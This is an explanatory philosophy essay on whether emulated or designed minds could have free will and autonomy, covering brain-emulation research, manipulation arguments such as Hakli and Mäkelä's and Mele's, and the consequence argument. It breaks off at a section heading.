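# Free will and autonomy in emulated human minds

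## What an emulated mind is and what it would be for one to be free

Whole brain emulation is the project of building a computer model of a particular brain, in enough detail that the model behaves as the brain would and for the same reasons. Nobody has done this for a human being. If somebody did, the resulting model, called an emulation, would think and decide as that person would. An emulation's operator is whoever controls the hardware and stored files it runs on.

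Philosophers disagree about whether an emulated mind could act freely. Some hold that an engineered mind cannot, because its decisions trace back to its designers. Others answer that human decisions trace back to genes, upbringing and earlier events. Much of the disagreement arises because people mean different things by "free", and some because they are unclear about what an emulation would be.

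### From a living brain to a running model

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008). A simulation gives the same outputs as its target for the same inputs, by any means, while an emulation must also reproduce the internal causes of those outputs, at a chosen level of biological detail. The report illustrates the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may reproduce her style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it will probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory, or report that there was none. The distinction matters for freedom because whether a person acted freely seems to depend on how she reached her decision, and the diary model does not reach decisions in anything like her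 way.

To make an emulation, researchers would have to scan a brain, model it and run the model.

Scanning a brain has two parts. While the brain is alive, researchers record its activity with electrodes or with fluorescent indicators that light up as neurons fire. After death, they map its wiring. They fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices under an electron microscope, use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice, and correct the software's mistakes by hand. The map shows which neurons connect to which, but not how strongly a connection acts or how readily a cell fires. The recordings help researchers estimate both.

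In the modelling step, each neuron becomes a calculation. This can be a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, or a set of equations for the flow of ions through the cell's membrane. The connections need rules for changing with use, or the model can't learn. Researchers then adjust the unknown quantities until the model's activity matches the recordings. For an emulation of a person, both the wiring and the recordings should come from that person, but Zanichelli and colleagues describe datasets that match structure and function in one individual as exceptionally rare. The simulated mouse cortex in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* has nearly ten million neurons, but its builders drew on reference databases, so it doesn't reproduce the cortex of any particular mouse.

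To run the model, a computer advances it moment by moment, feeds it signals from a simulated or robotic body, and passes its commands back to that body. Researchers can then compare what the model does with behaviour and brain activity that they did not use to fit it. Nobody knows yet how much biological detail the model needs. Hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells and the chemicals that shift whole circuits from one state to another may all matter, and most current models omit them.

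Lifelike behaviour is weak evidence that a model has the right internal workings. According to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, the company Eon Systems claims to have used an emulated fruit-fly brain to control a virtual fly, which walks, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) took a network with the wiring of a worm's nervous system and trained a second, artificial network to turn the first network's activity into the walking of an adult fly. A virtual fly's realistic walk therefore doesn't show that the network behind it is wired like a fly's brain.

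As of October 2026, the field has reached small animals but is a long way from humans. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (Michał Januszewski and Viren Jain, 3 September 2026) presents a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system as the largest brain map so far. It contains just over 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. A human brain has about 86 billion. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses, the junctions between neurons, is roughly a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and Zanichelli and colleagues count only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons as fully corrected. Recording neural activity is further behind than mapping, and no team has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University used 14,000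 graphics processors to simulate 86 billion neurons for about five minutes of brain time, at 1/120th of natural speed. But they extrapolated the wiring from a coarse MRI scan, as Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* explains, so the simulation matched a human brain in number of neurons and little else. The same essay, which is fairly optimistic, estimates that a running emulation of a human brain is still decades away.

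Whether an emulation would be conscious is itself disputed. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 people with relevant expertise about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median answer gave a 90% chance that such systems are possible in principle and a 50% chance that one will exist by 2050. Respondents rated brain simulations the most likely kind of system to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected the first conscious system to come from machine learning, so the 2050 figure is not a forecast about emulations. Caviola and Saad also warn that they probably recruited too many people who already took the idea seriously. A broader group, the professional philosophers surveyed in 2020 for Bourget and Chalmers's *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), was less sure. Of those who answered the question, 39.2% accepted or leaned towards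 the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 26.8% rejected it or leaned against it. The discussion here assumes that the emulation is conscious and does think, because otherwise there would be nobody whose freedom could be in doubt.

### What the words mean

A person is morally responsible for an action when it is appropriate to praise or blame them for it. If a man promises to feed his neighbour's cat and goes to a party instead, the neighbour may fairly blame him. If he had failed to feed it because a flood closed the road, she could be upset about the cat, but blaming him would be a mistake.

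Free will is the control over one's actions that moral responsibility requires. A driver who decides to run a red light because she is in a hurry has this control, but one who runs it because a seizure jerks her leg onto the pedal does not. Some writers define free will more strictly or more loosely, but its tie to responsibility is why the dispute about emulations matters in practice. If an emulation signs something or harms someone, people will want to know whether to hold it responsible.

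Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later. If it is true, the state of the world a century ago, together with the laws, already settled whether a woman would drink tea or coffee this morning. Her thinking would still be one of the causes of what she drank. Determinism also does not imply that anybody could have predicted her choice.

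Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people could have free will if determinism were true. Suppose a woman finds a wallet on a bus and hands it in because she thinks keeping it would be wrong. Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. A compatibilist can say that she acted freely even if the distant past fixed what she would do, because she acted on her own judgement and nobody forced her. Incompatibilism is the view that free will and determinism cannot both exist. An incompatibilist would say that if the past had already settled what she would do, handing in the wallet was not up to her in the way required for her to deserve credit. Libertarianism (unrelated to the political view) combines incompatibilism with the claim that people do have free will, so a libertarian who is confident that the woman acted freely has to conclude that the past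 did not fix what she did. Other incompatibilists conclude that nobody, including her, ever deserves credit for what they do.

Autonomy is governing one's life by values that are one's own, without being subject to another's control. A solicitor is autonomous, for example, if she gives up the law to run a bakery because she cares about baking, and nobody can order her back. A person can fail to meet either condition. A grown man whose father holds the money and picks his job for him may have values that are entirely his own but not get to live by them. A man who has just left a cult may no longer take orders from anyone but still live by values that the cult's leader drilled into him.

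Manipulation is changing what someone believes, wants or decides in ways that bypass or subvert their reasoning. An estate agent who points out that the roof is sound and the school is close gives the buyer reasons. If he invents a rival bidder so that she panics and signs that afternoon, he has manipulated her by making her reason from a fear he created.

Free will and autonomy are easy to confuse, but the case of a prisoner shows the difference. Prison staff decide when he wakes, what he eats, whom he sees and where he sleeps, so he has very little autonomy over most of his life. One evening his cellmate asks for help with a letter home, and he refuses out of spite. Being in prison doesn't excuse the refusal. He understood the request and could have helped, and the cellmate is right to resent it. So he has free will in that decision, as far as anyone ordinarily has it, despite having little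 autonomy.

On some views, a person can also have autonomy without free will. If determinism is true and incompatibilists are right, the baker has no free will. She still lives by her own values and answers to nobody, and most people would envy her life for that reason.

Most philosophers who answer surveys think that she would not lose it. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 (23%) completed the questionnaire. On free will, 59.2% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.8% towards libertarianism and 11.2% towards there being no free will. In a set of departments chosen to match the 2009 survey, PhilPapers' *Free will* shows compatibilism rising from 59.1% in 2009 to 62.8% in 2020. These figures cover only the philosophers who chose to respond, and Bourget and Chalmers decline to treat a majority among philosophers as evidence of the truth.

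The survey also doesn't establish whether the 59% would consider an emulated mind free. Compatibilism is only the view that determinism does not by itself rule out free will. Compatibilists disagree about whether a person who has been hypnotised or had values implanted is free.

### Ana and the contract

Ana is a forty-year-old bridge inspector. A large firm offers her a ten-year contract. The pay is good and she already does this kind of work well, but she would face a ruinous penalty if she left early. Ana hates being tied down. She once signed a five-year lease on a flat and regretted it within months. She thinks the offer over for a week, finds the decision closer than she expected, and turns it down.

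During that week, a laboratory scans her brain. Current mapping methods would kill her, so the story requires a scan that nobody can yet perform, one that leaves her unharmed and at home with the contract. The firm makes the same offer to four other minds, each running on an operator's machines.

A faithful copy is an emulation that runs as scanned, with no changes to its character. Ana's copy remembers the flat and has her pride in her work and her dread of being stuck. It goes back and forth much as she does, then declines without interference from the operator, who could have intervened.

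An edited copy starts from the same scan, but the operator changes its values or dispositions before switching it on. Here the operator reduces only the dread of being stuck, and doesn't intervene again once the emulation is running. The copy remembers the lease as well as Ana does but isn't troubled by it. It reads the contract carefully, asks a sensible question about the pension, and signs. Nothing in its week of thinking feels odd to it. On the trait that decided the matter, the copy now resembles a colleague of Ana's who never minded commitments. He signed the same contract last year, and no one thinks he was unfree.

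A designed mind is an artificial mind whose makers specified its character instead of copying it from a person. One such mind knows as much about bridges as Ana does. Its makers wanted an inspector who would stay, so they gave it a liking for long commitments from the start. It weighs the terms of the contract and signs. It had no earlier self whose wishes the makers overrode, so no one can complain of having been changed.

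A steered copy is an emulation whose states an operator alters while it deliberates. It begins as a faithful copy of the original person, including the person's dread of signing. The operator monitors its thinking and damps the activity that carries the dread whenever it starts to build. To the copy, the dread seems to keep coming up and fading, and at the end of the week it signs. If the operator then leaves it alone, by morning the dread has returned and the copy regrets signing.

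Ana's colleague signed freely, if anyone does anything freely, so we can't tell whether a mind was free from whether it signed or declined. The cases differ in where a mind's character came from, what the mind can do when it decides, and who can interfere. The faithful copy has Ana's character and way of thinking, but it runs on something different and has an operator. In the edited copy, one disposition has a different origin, but nothing disturbs the deliberation that follows. The designed mind's whole character comes from other people's plans. The steered copy has Ana's own character, but someone else intervenes in its deliberation. An argument that applies to one of these differences may not apply to the others, and much of the trouble in the dispute comes from switching between them without saying so.

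We can also leave aside whether any of these minds is Ana, because a mind does not have to be Ana to be free, any more than her colleague does. Many philosophers would deny that any of them is Ana. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, 54.2% of those who answered a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation accepted or leaned towards calling it death, and 27.5% survival.

Biological Ana is the standard for comparison. She did not choose her genes or her childhood, and if determinism is true, the past fixed her refusal too. Any effect this has on her freedom applies to everyone, so it cannot count as a special defect of a mind on a computer. "Freedom" has to cover both free will and autonomy, since a mind might, like the prisoner, keep one and lack most of the other. The question is which, if any, of the faithful copy, the edited copy, the designed mind and the steered copy has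 a problem of freedom that biological Ana does not have.

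## The argument that a designed mind is not free

The designed mind signed the firm's contract because its makers had given it a liking for long commitments. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), the philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that a mind like this would not be responsible for what it did, however intelligent or thoughtful it was, because other people engineered its values. They defend the same position in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019). Both papers are about robots, and it is not obvious how much of the argument applies to emulations.

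### The argument step by step

People who deny that robots could be responsible usually name something that robots lack, such as consciousness, emotions or the ability to suffer when punished. Hakli and Mäkelä point out that engineers can always promise to build the missing thing into the next model. So they concede the lot. Imagine a robot that is conscious, has feelings, understands moral reasons, and can examine its own values and adopt the ones it thinks best supported. Even this robot might not be responsible, they say, because it matters how it came to be that way. The argument runs roughly as follows:

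1. A robot could have every capacity that moral agency requires.
2. Its makers engineered at least some of its values, and it cannot get rid of them.
3. A human being with implanted values that she cannot get rid of is not autonomous in acting on them, even if her mind now works just like that of someone who is.
4. Engineered values are like implanted values in the way that matters.
5. So the robot is not autonomous when it acts on its engineered values. Since responsibility requires autonomy, it is not responsible for those actions either.

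Autonomy here mainly means having values that are one's own. The prisoner who refused to help with a letter could be autonomous in this sense even though the prison staff control his life, so Hakli and Mäkelä can still blame him.

The claim about implanted values relies on the philosopher Alfred Mele's theory, which makes autonomy depend partly on a person's past. In one of his examples, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful thought she has decided that many things matter more to her than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires brainwashers, who give Beth Ann's priorities and erase her competing values. Beth now works as Ann does, and when she reflects on her new life, she approves of it as fully as Ann approves of hers. Mele says that Ann is autonomous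 and Beth isn't. Nothing relevant in their present psychology separates them, so if he is right, the difference must lie in how they got their values.

A newly built robot isn't much like Beth, though, because the brainwashers destroyed her considered values and the robot had none to destroy. To address this difference, Hakli and Mäkelä use another of Mele's cases, in which a devil creates an agent from scratch with certain values already fixed, along with its reasons for approving of them. The devil doesn't bypass the agent's judgement, because the agent didn't exist beforehand. Mele still calls the values compelled, because the agent cannot shed them and did not arrange to be in that condition. By this he means that the agent's own psychology keeps it from doing anything that would let it drop or seriously weaken them.

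Hakli and Mäkelä argue that learning from experience doesn't make a robot free, even if it ends up surprising its designers. A robot with no motives would never do anything, including learn, so its makers have to give it a first motive. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, this is the reward function, a rule for scoring how well the system is doing. Whatever the robot learns serves that first motive, which it can't get rid of.

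Hakli and Mäkelä present the 2016 argument cautiously. They say they are trying to explain why most people feel that robots are not moral agents, and that they have not settled the question. In the 2019 version they are firmer and describe robots' goals and values as "necessarily manipulated". *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* quotes this passage as an objection it has to answer.

### Why companies might be different

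Simon Courtenage, a computer scientist at the University of Westminster, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (2023), he distinguishes limiting what someone can do from tampering with how they choose. Suppose a man wants a woman to suffer and secretly stands ready to block anything his friend does that would spare her. The friend can still be to blame for hurting her if he wanted to hurt her. But if the man has altered his friend's mind so that the friend can't conceive of doing anything else, the friend is not to blame. Courtenage thinks that designing a machine interferes in both ways, because the design restricts the machine's options and settles what it wants, without the machine's knowledge. He concludes that a machine is in the position of someone under permanent covert manipulation.

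Companies pose a problem for this argument, because people design them too. Founders write down a company's purpose, its rules and who makes which decisions. Yet when a chemicals firm poisons a river, people blame the firm as well as its staff. Courtenage answers that a company is made of people whom its founders did not design. If the directors come to care about rivers, they can rewrite the company's policies. The founders' influence is therefore only partial, and he holds that manipulation excuses an agent only when it is total. A machine may have users and administrators, but it isn't made of them, so their free will doesn't become part of its will.

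Hakli and Mäkelä draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. They think it would be unfair to hold a group responsible in its own right because its members gave it its purpose and still control everything it does. In their view, a robot is better off than a company in one respect, since its makers can at some point stop controlling it.

Courtenage's rule that only total manipulation excuses is hard to accept. Suppose the brainwashers had changed Beth's attitude to work but left her sense of humour and her love of her family alone. The manipulation would be partial, but it would still be strange to hold her responsible for neglecting everything else in favour of work. The steered copy is another counterexample, because the operator changes only the dread of being stuck, and that is enough to get the contract signed. Responsibility seems to depend less on how much of a mind somebody has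 tampered with than on whether the tampering decided the action.

Without the rule, Courtenage needs another reason to exempt companies. The obvious one is that companies can revise their purposes, but then a machine that could revise its purposes ought to be exempt too, and he denies this. He says a machine that rewrites its own code still judges the changes by standards that came from its original design, so it never becomes independent of that design. This is true, but people are in much the same position. When Ana reconsiders what she wants from life, she has to use values she already has, and she did not choose the earliest of them. Courtenage is more convincing when he rejects the idea that a little randomness would set a machine free. A machine that acts on the equivalent of a dice roll hasn't thereby intended the resulting action, and its designers programmed it to roll the dice.

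Courtenage concedes that a loose enough design might leave a robot enough freedom to be responsible. His example is a robot whose makers want it to make people happy by being happy itself. They give it a general idea of happiness and leave it to learn the rest from the happy people it meets. He compares the influence of such a design to the influence that educators have on the rest of us. He doesn't say where the threshold lies, but once he allows one, we can't tell whether a machine is responsible just from the fact that somebody designed it, and would have to know how tightly the design controls it.

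### Is programming a mind like manipulating a person?

Benjamin Matheson had already questioned this comparison in *Manipulation, Moral Responsibility, and Machines* (2012). He was answering incompatibilists who argue from the case of a programmed man that nobody in a deterministic world is responsible, but his reply works equally well against Hakli and Mäkelä.

Matheson distinguishes strong programming from weak programming. Bert's programming is strong. His programmers have made him permanently selfish, and whenever he is about to have an unselfish thought that might take hold, the programming intervenes and returns him to selfish ones. Cathy's programming is weak. Early in her life, her programmers arranged her brain to resemble the young brain of somebody who later grew up selfish, and then they left her alone. She takes an active part in becoming selfish, and she might have turned out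 differently if she had met a kind friend at the right moment.

Matheson thinks that Cathy is responsible for her selfishness and Bert isn't. He thinks manipulation excuses people when it overrides something about them. A robber who forces a customer at gunpoint to empty a till overrides the customer's intentions. Cathy's programmers overrode nothing, because she had no earlier character. Matheson suspects that people who still see her as a victim are picturing a soul, a real Cathy whom the programming suppresses. He adds that even if she had a soul, it couldn't matter to responsibility, since we hold each other responsible without knowing whether anyone has one. Androids built to resemble human beings would be in Cathy's position, so they too could be responsible.

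The suggestion about souls is the weakest part of Matheson's argument, which offers no evidence that people who pity Cathy have a soul in mind. They may simply dislike the idea of someone arranging her character for their own purposes. Hakli and Mäkelä's argument doesn't depend on souls. They count the values of the devil's creature as compelled because it cannot get rid of them, even though there was nothing in the creature to override.

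But a good friend might have changed Cathy, and perhaps still could. If so, she can shed her selfishness, and it isn't compelled by Hakli and Mäkelä's own definition. To show that she is not responsible, they would have to find a deeper value that she acts on and could never lose. The point about learning was meant to show that robots have such a value, since every robot needs some motive to start with.

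But human babies also need a starting motive, because a newborn without one wouldn't learn anything. Babies are born wanting food, warmth and company, and they learn nearly everything else in the course of getting them. Hakli and Mäkelä can't reply that no engineer installed these wants, because they say that a compelled value need not come from an agent. If a starting motive that can't be shed is enough to undermine responsibility for whatever develops from it, then it undermines human responsibility too.

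Hakli and Mäkelä could answer that people can change far more than robots can. They describe a soldier's son who absorbs his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing he grows uneasy, goes through a long crisis, gives up almost everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could change like this. That doubt is reasonable for existing robots, but Hakli and Mäkelä have already granted, for the sake of argument, that a robot could reflect on its values and adopt the ones it finds best supported. Such a robot could presumably leave the army. It would keep some of its original motives, but the son must have kept some of his too, because his unease had to come from them.

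### Does the past matter at all?

One can also deny that an agent's history affects its responsibility. Many lists of what a moral agent needs mention only what the agent can do now. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025), which Hakli and Mäkelä helped write, lists being able to choose freely, to deliberate about what one ought to do, and to act on the result. The paper shows how naturally one can describe a responsible agent without asking where its values came from, though it isn't a retraction, because it is about human beings who use assistive devices.

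Zacharus Gudmunsen's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), takes a position fairly close to Hakli and Mäkelä's. It argues that designed systems are generally not autonomous and so not responsible, though a few special kinds of design might produce one that is both. The thesis recommends evolving artificial moral agents, building on the simulated organisms that artificial life researchers study. This probably would not satisfy Hakli and Mäkelä, because if values can be compelled without anyone compelling them, then blind selection can just as easily as an engineer leave a creature with a motive it cannot give up.

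By 2025 Gudmunsen was defending a stronger claim, that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility. The argument starts from design cases, which are invented examples of agents who seem not to be responsible because somebody designed them. Philosophers reply to these cases in different ways, depending on their theory of responsibility. Gudmunsen applies the replies to artificial agents and finds that each allows a designed agent to be responsible, but that some constrain the designer much more than others.

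The constraints on engineers could depend on what freedom requires. If it requires only present abilities, engineers need only supply them. If an agent must also have helped form its values, they can't build a finished bridge inspector and switch it on. They would have to build something more like a child, and give it time and varied company.

Hakli and Mäkelä say that robots have engineered characters "by practical necessity", so they could grant that a responsible robot is conceivable but still insist that nobody can make one. They would then need to explain why engineers could never meet the constraints. Their reason is that every robot needs a starting motive, but every child needs one too.

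Part of the argument still holds. A mind does seem to lack something that Ana has if it acts on a value it could never question or lose because somebody fixed that value in advance. This objection applies to some designed minds, and it concerns their inability to change more than the fact that they were designed.

### The designed mind, the edited copy and the steered copy

Whether the designed inspector signed freely then depends on details that the story left open. Suppose its liking for long commitments cannot change, so that even after ten miserable years it still wants to stay every time it reconsiders. Hakli and Mäkelä would have a strong case that it is not responsible for signing. Courtenage would agree, since its makers designed it for exactly this kind of choice. Matheson would first want to know whether something blocks its doubts, as in Bert's case, or whether it never has any.

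Suppose instead that the designed mind could come to hate long contracts, perhaps after regretting one as Ana regretted her lease. Its makers would then have influenced it much as a family of inspectors influences a daughter who becomes an inspector too. Under Hakli and Mäkelä's argument, the mind would be excused from the contract only if the daughter were also excused.

The edited copy resembles Beth more than it resembles a robot, because the operator removed something Ana had without asking her. But the brainwashers gave Beth new priorities, whereas the operator only reduced a dread. The copy signs because the pay is good and it takes pride in the work, and both motives are Ana's. To fault the signature, Hakli and Mäkelä would have to say that removing a reason against an action can compromise the action as badly as implanting a reason for it. That is plausible, since Beth would hardly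 have become an Ann if the brainwashers had left her competing values in place. They would also need to know whether the dread could return. If one more bad lease would bring it back, the edit looks more like very effective therapy given without consent than like compulsion.

The steered copy is unfree because its operator repeatedly damps the dread, which is close to what happens to Bert. Even Matheson, the most willing of these writers to hold programmed minds responsible, would excuse the copy. The argument about design doesn't apply here, because nobody has engineered the copy's values.

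### Designing a character and copying one

The faithful copy is also engineered, and building it takes far more work than building any robot. But the engineers adjust the model until it matches Ana, and they have no say in what she is like. If she had loved long contracts, a faithful copy would have loved them too, whatever the engineers preferred. A designer instead starts from a description of the character somebody wants and changes the mind until it fits. In Hakli and Mäkelä's argument, the makers fix the robot's values. The people who scan a brain don't fix the copy's values, so the argument as it stands doesn't apply to the faithful copy.

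Without additions, the argument applies to a faithful copy only if the copy's history began when the operator switched it on. The devil's creature has compelled values because it came into existence with them and can't shed them. The copy had all its values when it was switched on, so if its history began then, any it can't shed would also count as compelled.

But it is odd to start the history at the scan, since the copy's dread of being tied down goes back to Ana's lease. Even if we did start there, the copy can shed whatever Ana can shed. If she could talk herself out of the dread over a few years, so could the copy. They differ only where Ana deliberately made one of her own values permanent, because she arranged that and the copy didn't, unless the copy is Ana. So whether the copy is Ana matters here only for this rare sort of value.

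The other ways of extending the argument look for something that the engineers or the operator did choose.

An operator who wants a contented long-term inspector might scan fifty inspectors and run only the one most likely to sign. That operator has chosen the emulation's character without designing it. An employer who interviews fifty inspectors and hires Ana's colleague, the one who never minded commitments, has done much the same, and the colleague is no less free for having been chosen. Hiring somebody doesn't bring him into existence, as running a scan does with an emulation. But a woman who picks a patient man to have children with, hoping that they will be patient too, also influences what sort of person will exist. If that sort of choice took away freedom, her patient children would not be free. With millions of scans to search, an operator could find almost any character they wanted.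 This would make the operator more responsible for what the emulation did, but it wouldn't make the emulation any less free than the person scanned, who would have signed as well.

The operator may also choose which copy to run. Ana found the decision close, so if the operator starts many copies and varies their week a little, some of them will probably sign. The operator can keep one of those and shut down the rest. This is a horrible thing to do to the others, and it shows how much power an operator has. But the selection can't have made the surviving copy sign, because the operator chose that copy after it had decided. A teacher who asks the class for a volunteer and takes the first pupil to raise a hand hasn't manipulated that pupil. If the operator instead designs the variations to push the copies towards signing, there is a different complaint, about what the operator did to them during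 the week.

The most promising extension concerns what the modellers leave out. A copy modelled without hormones, for instance, might be calmer than Ana. If the modellers left them out because they wanted a calmer inspector, they have made an edited copy and should call it one. If they didn't know hormones mattered, the copy still isn't faithful, but nobody chose its temperament. Hakli and Mäkelä could say that it makes no difference whether anyone chose it, since compulsion doesn't require an agent. They would then have to say the same about a man whose thyroid disease has made him placid for life, but people usually think he is still responsible for the contracts he signs.

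Parents also leave things out. A couple might raise a daughter without ever letting her see cruelty treated as a joke, starting long before she could have an opinion about it. Mele's account of innate values, which Hakli and Mäkelä adopt, covers agents whose values somebody engineered after they came into existence but before they had any control over their mental lives. Suppose the upbringing works so well that she grows up unable to be cruel, and nothing she could do would change that. By Hakli and Mäkelä's test, her kindness is compelled and she deserves no credit for it. They could accept that conclusion, or they could say that a good upbringing is the wrong kind of cause to count as engineering. They would then have to explain how the two differ, and planning alone can't be the difference, because her parents planned her upbringing.

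## Human decisions also have prior causes

It is hard to object to designed minds without also objecting to ordinary people, as the example of the couple who raised a daughter incapable of cruelty shows. People can draw either of two opposite conclusions from this.

If Ana could freely turn the contract down without having chosen her genes or her upbringing, then a mind doesn't have to choose its own character to be free, and the designed mind may have signed freely too. But if the designed mind is unfree because it acts on a character it never chose, then Ana is unfree for the same reason.

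Both arguments assume that Ana and the designed mind don't differ in any relevant way. That assumption implies only that both are free or neither is. To decide which, we have to be surer about one of them than about the other. It is natural to be surer about Ana, since we have spent our lives among people like her and have never met a designed mind. But some philosophers argue that humans are not free, or would not be if determinism were true, and several of their arguments don't mention a designer.

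### The consequence argument

In *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (1975), Peter van Inwagen imagines a judge who can spare a condemned criminal by raising his right hand at a certain moment. After thinking it over calmly and under no pressure, the judge keeps his hand down, and the criminal dies. Van Inwagen argues that if determinism is true, the judge could not have raised his hand. He defines free will as the ability to act otherwise than one does, so he concludes that it is incompatible with determinism.

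Let the early description be a true and complete statement of how the world was at some instant before the judge's birth. Let the late description be a true and complete statement of how it was when he kept his hand down. The argument then goes like this:

1. If determinism is true, the early description and the laws of physics together entail the late description.
2. If the judge had raised his hand, the late description would have been false.
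3. So if he could have raised his hand, he could have made the late description false.
4. If he could have made the late description false, and the early description and the laws together entail it, then he could have made the combination of the early description and the laws false.
5. If he could have made that combination false, he could have made the laws false, because the early description concerns only what happened before he was born.
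6. He could not have made the laws false.
7. Therefore, if determinism is true, he could not have raised his hand.

Van Inwagen supports step 6 by imagining that nothing ever travels faster than light, but that a physicist could build a machine to send protons at twice that speed. He argues that the speed limit would then not be a law of physics, even if the physicist never built the machine, because nobody can make a real law false.

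Nothing here depends on the details of the judge's case. If the argument works, then Ana, given determinism, could not have signed.

Compatibilists used to reply that "she could have signed" only means that she would have signed if she had chosen to, which may well be true even if the past fixed her choice. But a man might have such a phobia of red sweets that he can't bring himself to choose one. He would pick one up if he chose to, yet he isn't able to. McKenna (2014), himself a compatibilist, calls such counterexamples devastating in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*.

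In 1983 van Inwagen restated the argument with a rule about choice. If nobody has any choice about one fact, or about whether a second fact follows from it, then nobody has any choice about the second fact. We have no choice about the distant past, the laws of nature, or what follows from them, so we have no choice about what we do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) gives a counterexample to the rule that Thomas McKay and David Johnson published in 1996. A fair coin lies on a table, and nobody tosses it, though somebody could have. Nobody had a choice about its not landing heads, since nobody can make a fair coin land heads, and the same goes for tails. But people did have a choice about its landing neither way, contrary to the rule, because any of them could have tossed it. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and redefined having no choice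 about a fact. In the new sense, people have no choice about a fact only if nothing they could do might make it false. Tossing the coin might have made it land heads, so the counterexample no longer applies, and the past and the laws still seem to be beyond anyone's choice.

David Lewis's 1981 objection is harder to answer. If determinism is true, then had Ana signed, either the distant past or the laws would have been different. Lewis denied that she would therefore need a magical power over either one. If she had woken up cheerful this morning, she would probably have slept better last night, but her cheerfulness would not have improved her sleep. Similarly, if she had signed, something earlier would have been different, but her signing would not have caused the difference. Incompatibilists answer that an option is open to Ana only if she could take it with the past and the laws exactly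 as they are. Compatibilists reject this condition, and it is hard to see what could persuade them to accept it.

The dispute is about what "could" means, and neither side's argument depends on what a mind runs on or who made it. If determinism is true and the consequence argument is sound, then Ana, her faithful copy and the designed mind all lack the ability to do otherwise, and for the same reason.

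### Being responsible for what you are

Clarence Darrow, pleading in 1924 for a rich young client, told the court that the boy "did not make himself". Neither did anyone else. Galen Strawson turned this thought into an argument that nobody can be truly responsible for anything:

1. When you act for reasons, what you do depends on what you are like, and especially on what you value.
2. So to be responsible for what you do, you must be responsible for what you are like, at least in the respects that led you to do it.
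3. To be responsible for being like that, you must have chosen to be like that.
4. To make that choice, you must already have had some values to choose by, and you must be responsible for those values too.
5. To be responsible for those, you must have chosen them by still earlier values, and so on without end.
6. Nobody can complete an endless series of choices, so nobody is responsible for what they do.

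The argument doesn't depend on determinism. If chance formed part of Ana's character, she didn't choose that part either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the name "impossibilism" for the view that creatures like us could not have free will whether or not determinism is true.

The series of choices ends sooner for the designed mind than for Ana. Its makers gave it a full set of adult values on its first day, whereas she has spent decades revising hers. But Strawson's argument requires only that the series end with something the agent didn't choose, so its length doesn't matter. An emulation that could edit its own values would be no better off, for the reason Courtenage gave about machines that rewrite their own code.

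The demand in step 3 is very strong. People plant gardens without making anything from nothing, and they change their own characters in the same partial way. A man who knows he is short-tempered can learn to leave the room, and after some years he may become patient, partly through his own efforts. He didn't choose the values that made him ashamed of his temper, but Strawson needs a reason to think that this matters. McKenna thinks the demand for ultimate origins only expresses what incompatibilists already believe, so it can't be used to persuade anyone else. That seems right about the demand taken alone. To persuade the undecided, an incompatibilist needs an example of someone who has shaped himself in all the ordinary ways and still seems not to be responsible, which manipulation arguments are meant to supply.

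### The goddess's plan

Alfred Mele, whose theory of compelled values Hakli and Mäkelä borrowed, published the best-known example in its current form in 2006. Diana is a goddess in a deterministic universe. She knows the laws of nature and the state of everything, and she wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She works out that a particular fertilised egg, or zygote, will grow into a man who will bring the event about, so she assembles that zygote atom by atom in a woman's womb and leaves it to grow. Ernie, the man it becomes, is sane, well informed and exceptionally self-controlled. Thirty years later he thinks carefully, decides that a certain action is best, and performs it, just as Diana planned. To stop readers wondering about the rest of his life, Mele adds that she planned all of that too. He then argues:

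1. Because of the way his zygote came about, Ernie is not free and not responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility go, there is no significant difference between the way his zygote came about and the way any normal human zygote comes about in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

To support the second premise, Mele imagines another deterministic universe, where the same zygote forms in the usual way and the man it becomes leads exactly the same life. Neither man had any say in what produced his zygote, the state of the world at the time, or the laws of nature. Mele doesn't endorse the whole argument, but it keeps him from becoming a compatibilist.

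Mele also stipulates that any values Ernie can't shed play no part in what he does. Hakli and Mäkelä's complaint about robots therefore doesn't apply to him, and if he is unfree, it must be for some other reason.

Patrick Todd asks why, if Diana really gave Ernie free will, she isn't nervous about how he will use it. He takes her calm as a sign that Ernie could not do otherwise. But confidence about what someone will do is often compatible with their freedom. Ana might leave her purse with an old friend and feel no anxiety because she knows the friend is honest. Todd can answer that Diana has a proof, while Ana has only trust. However, Diana's proof relies on the past and the laws of nature, so inferring from it that Ernie could not do otherwise requires the consequence argument again.

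### Four ways to make a murderer

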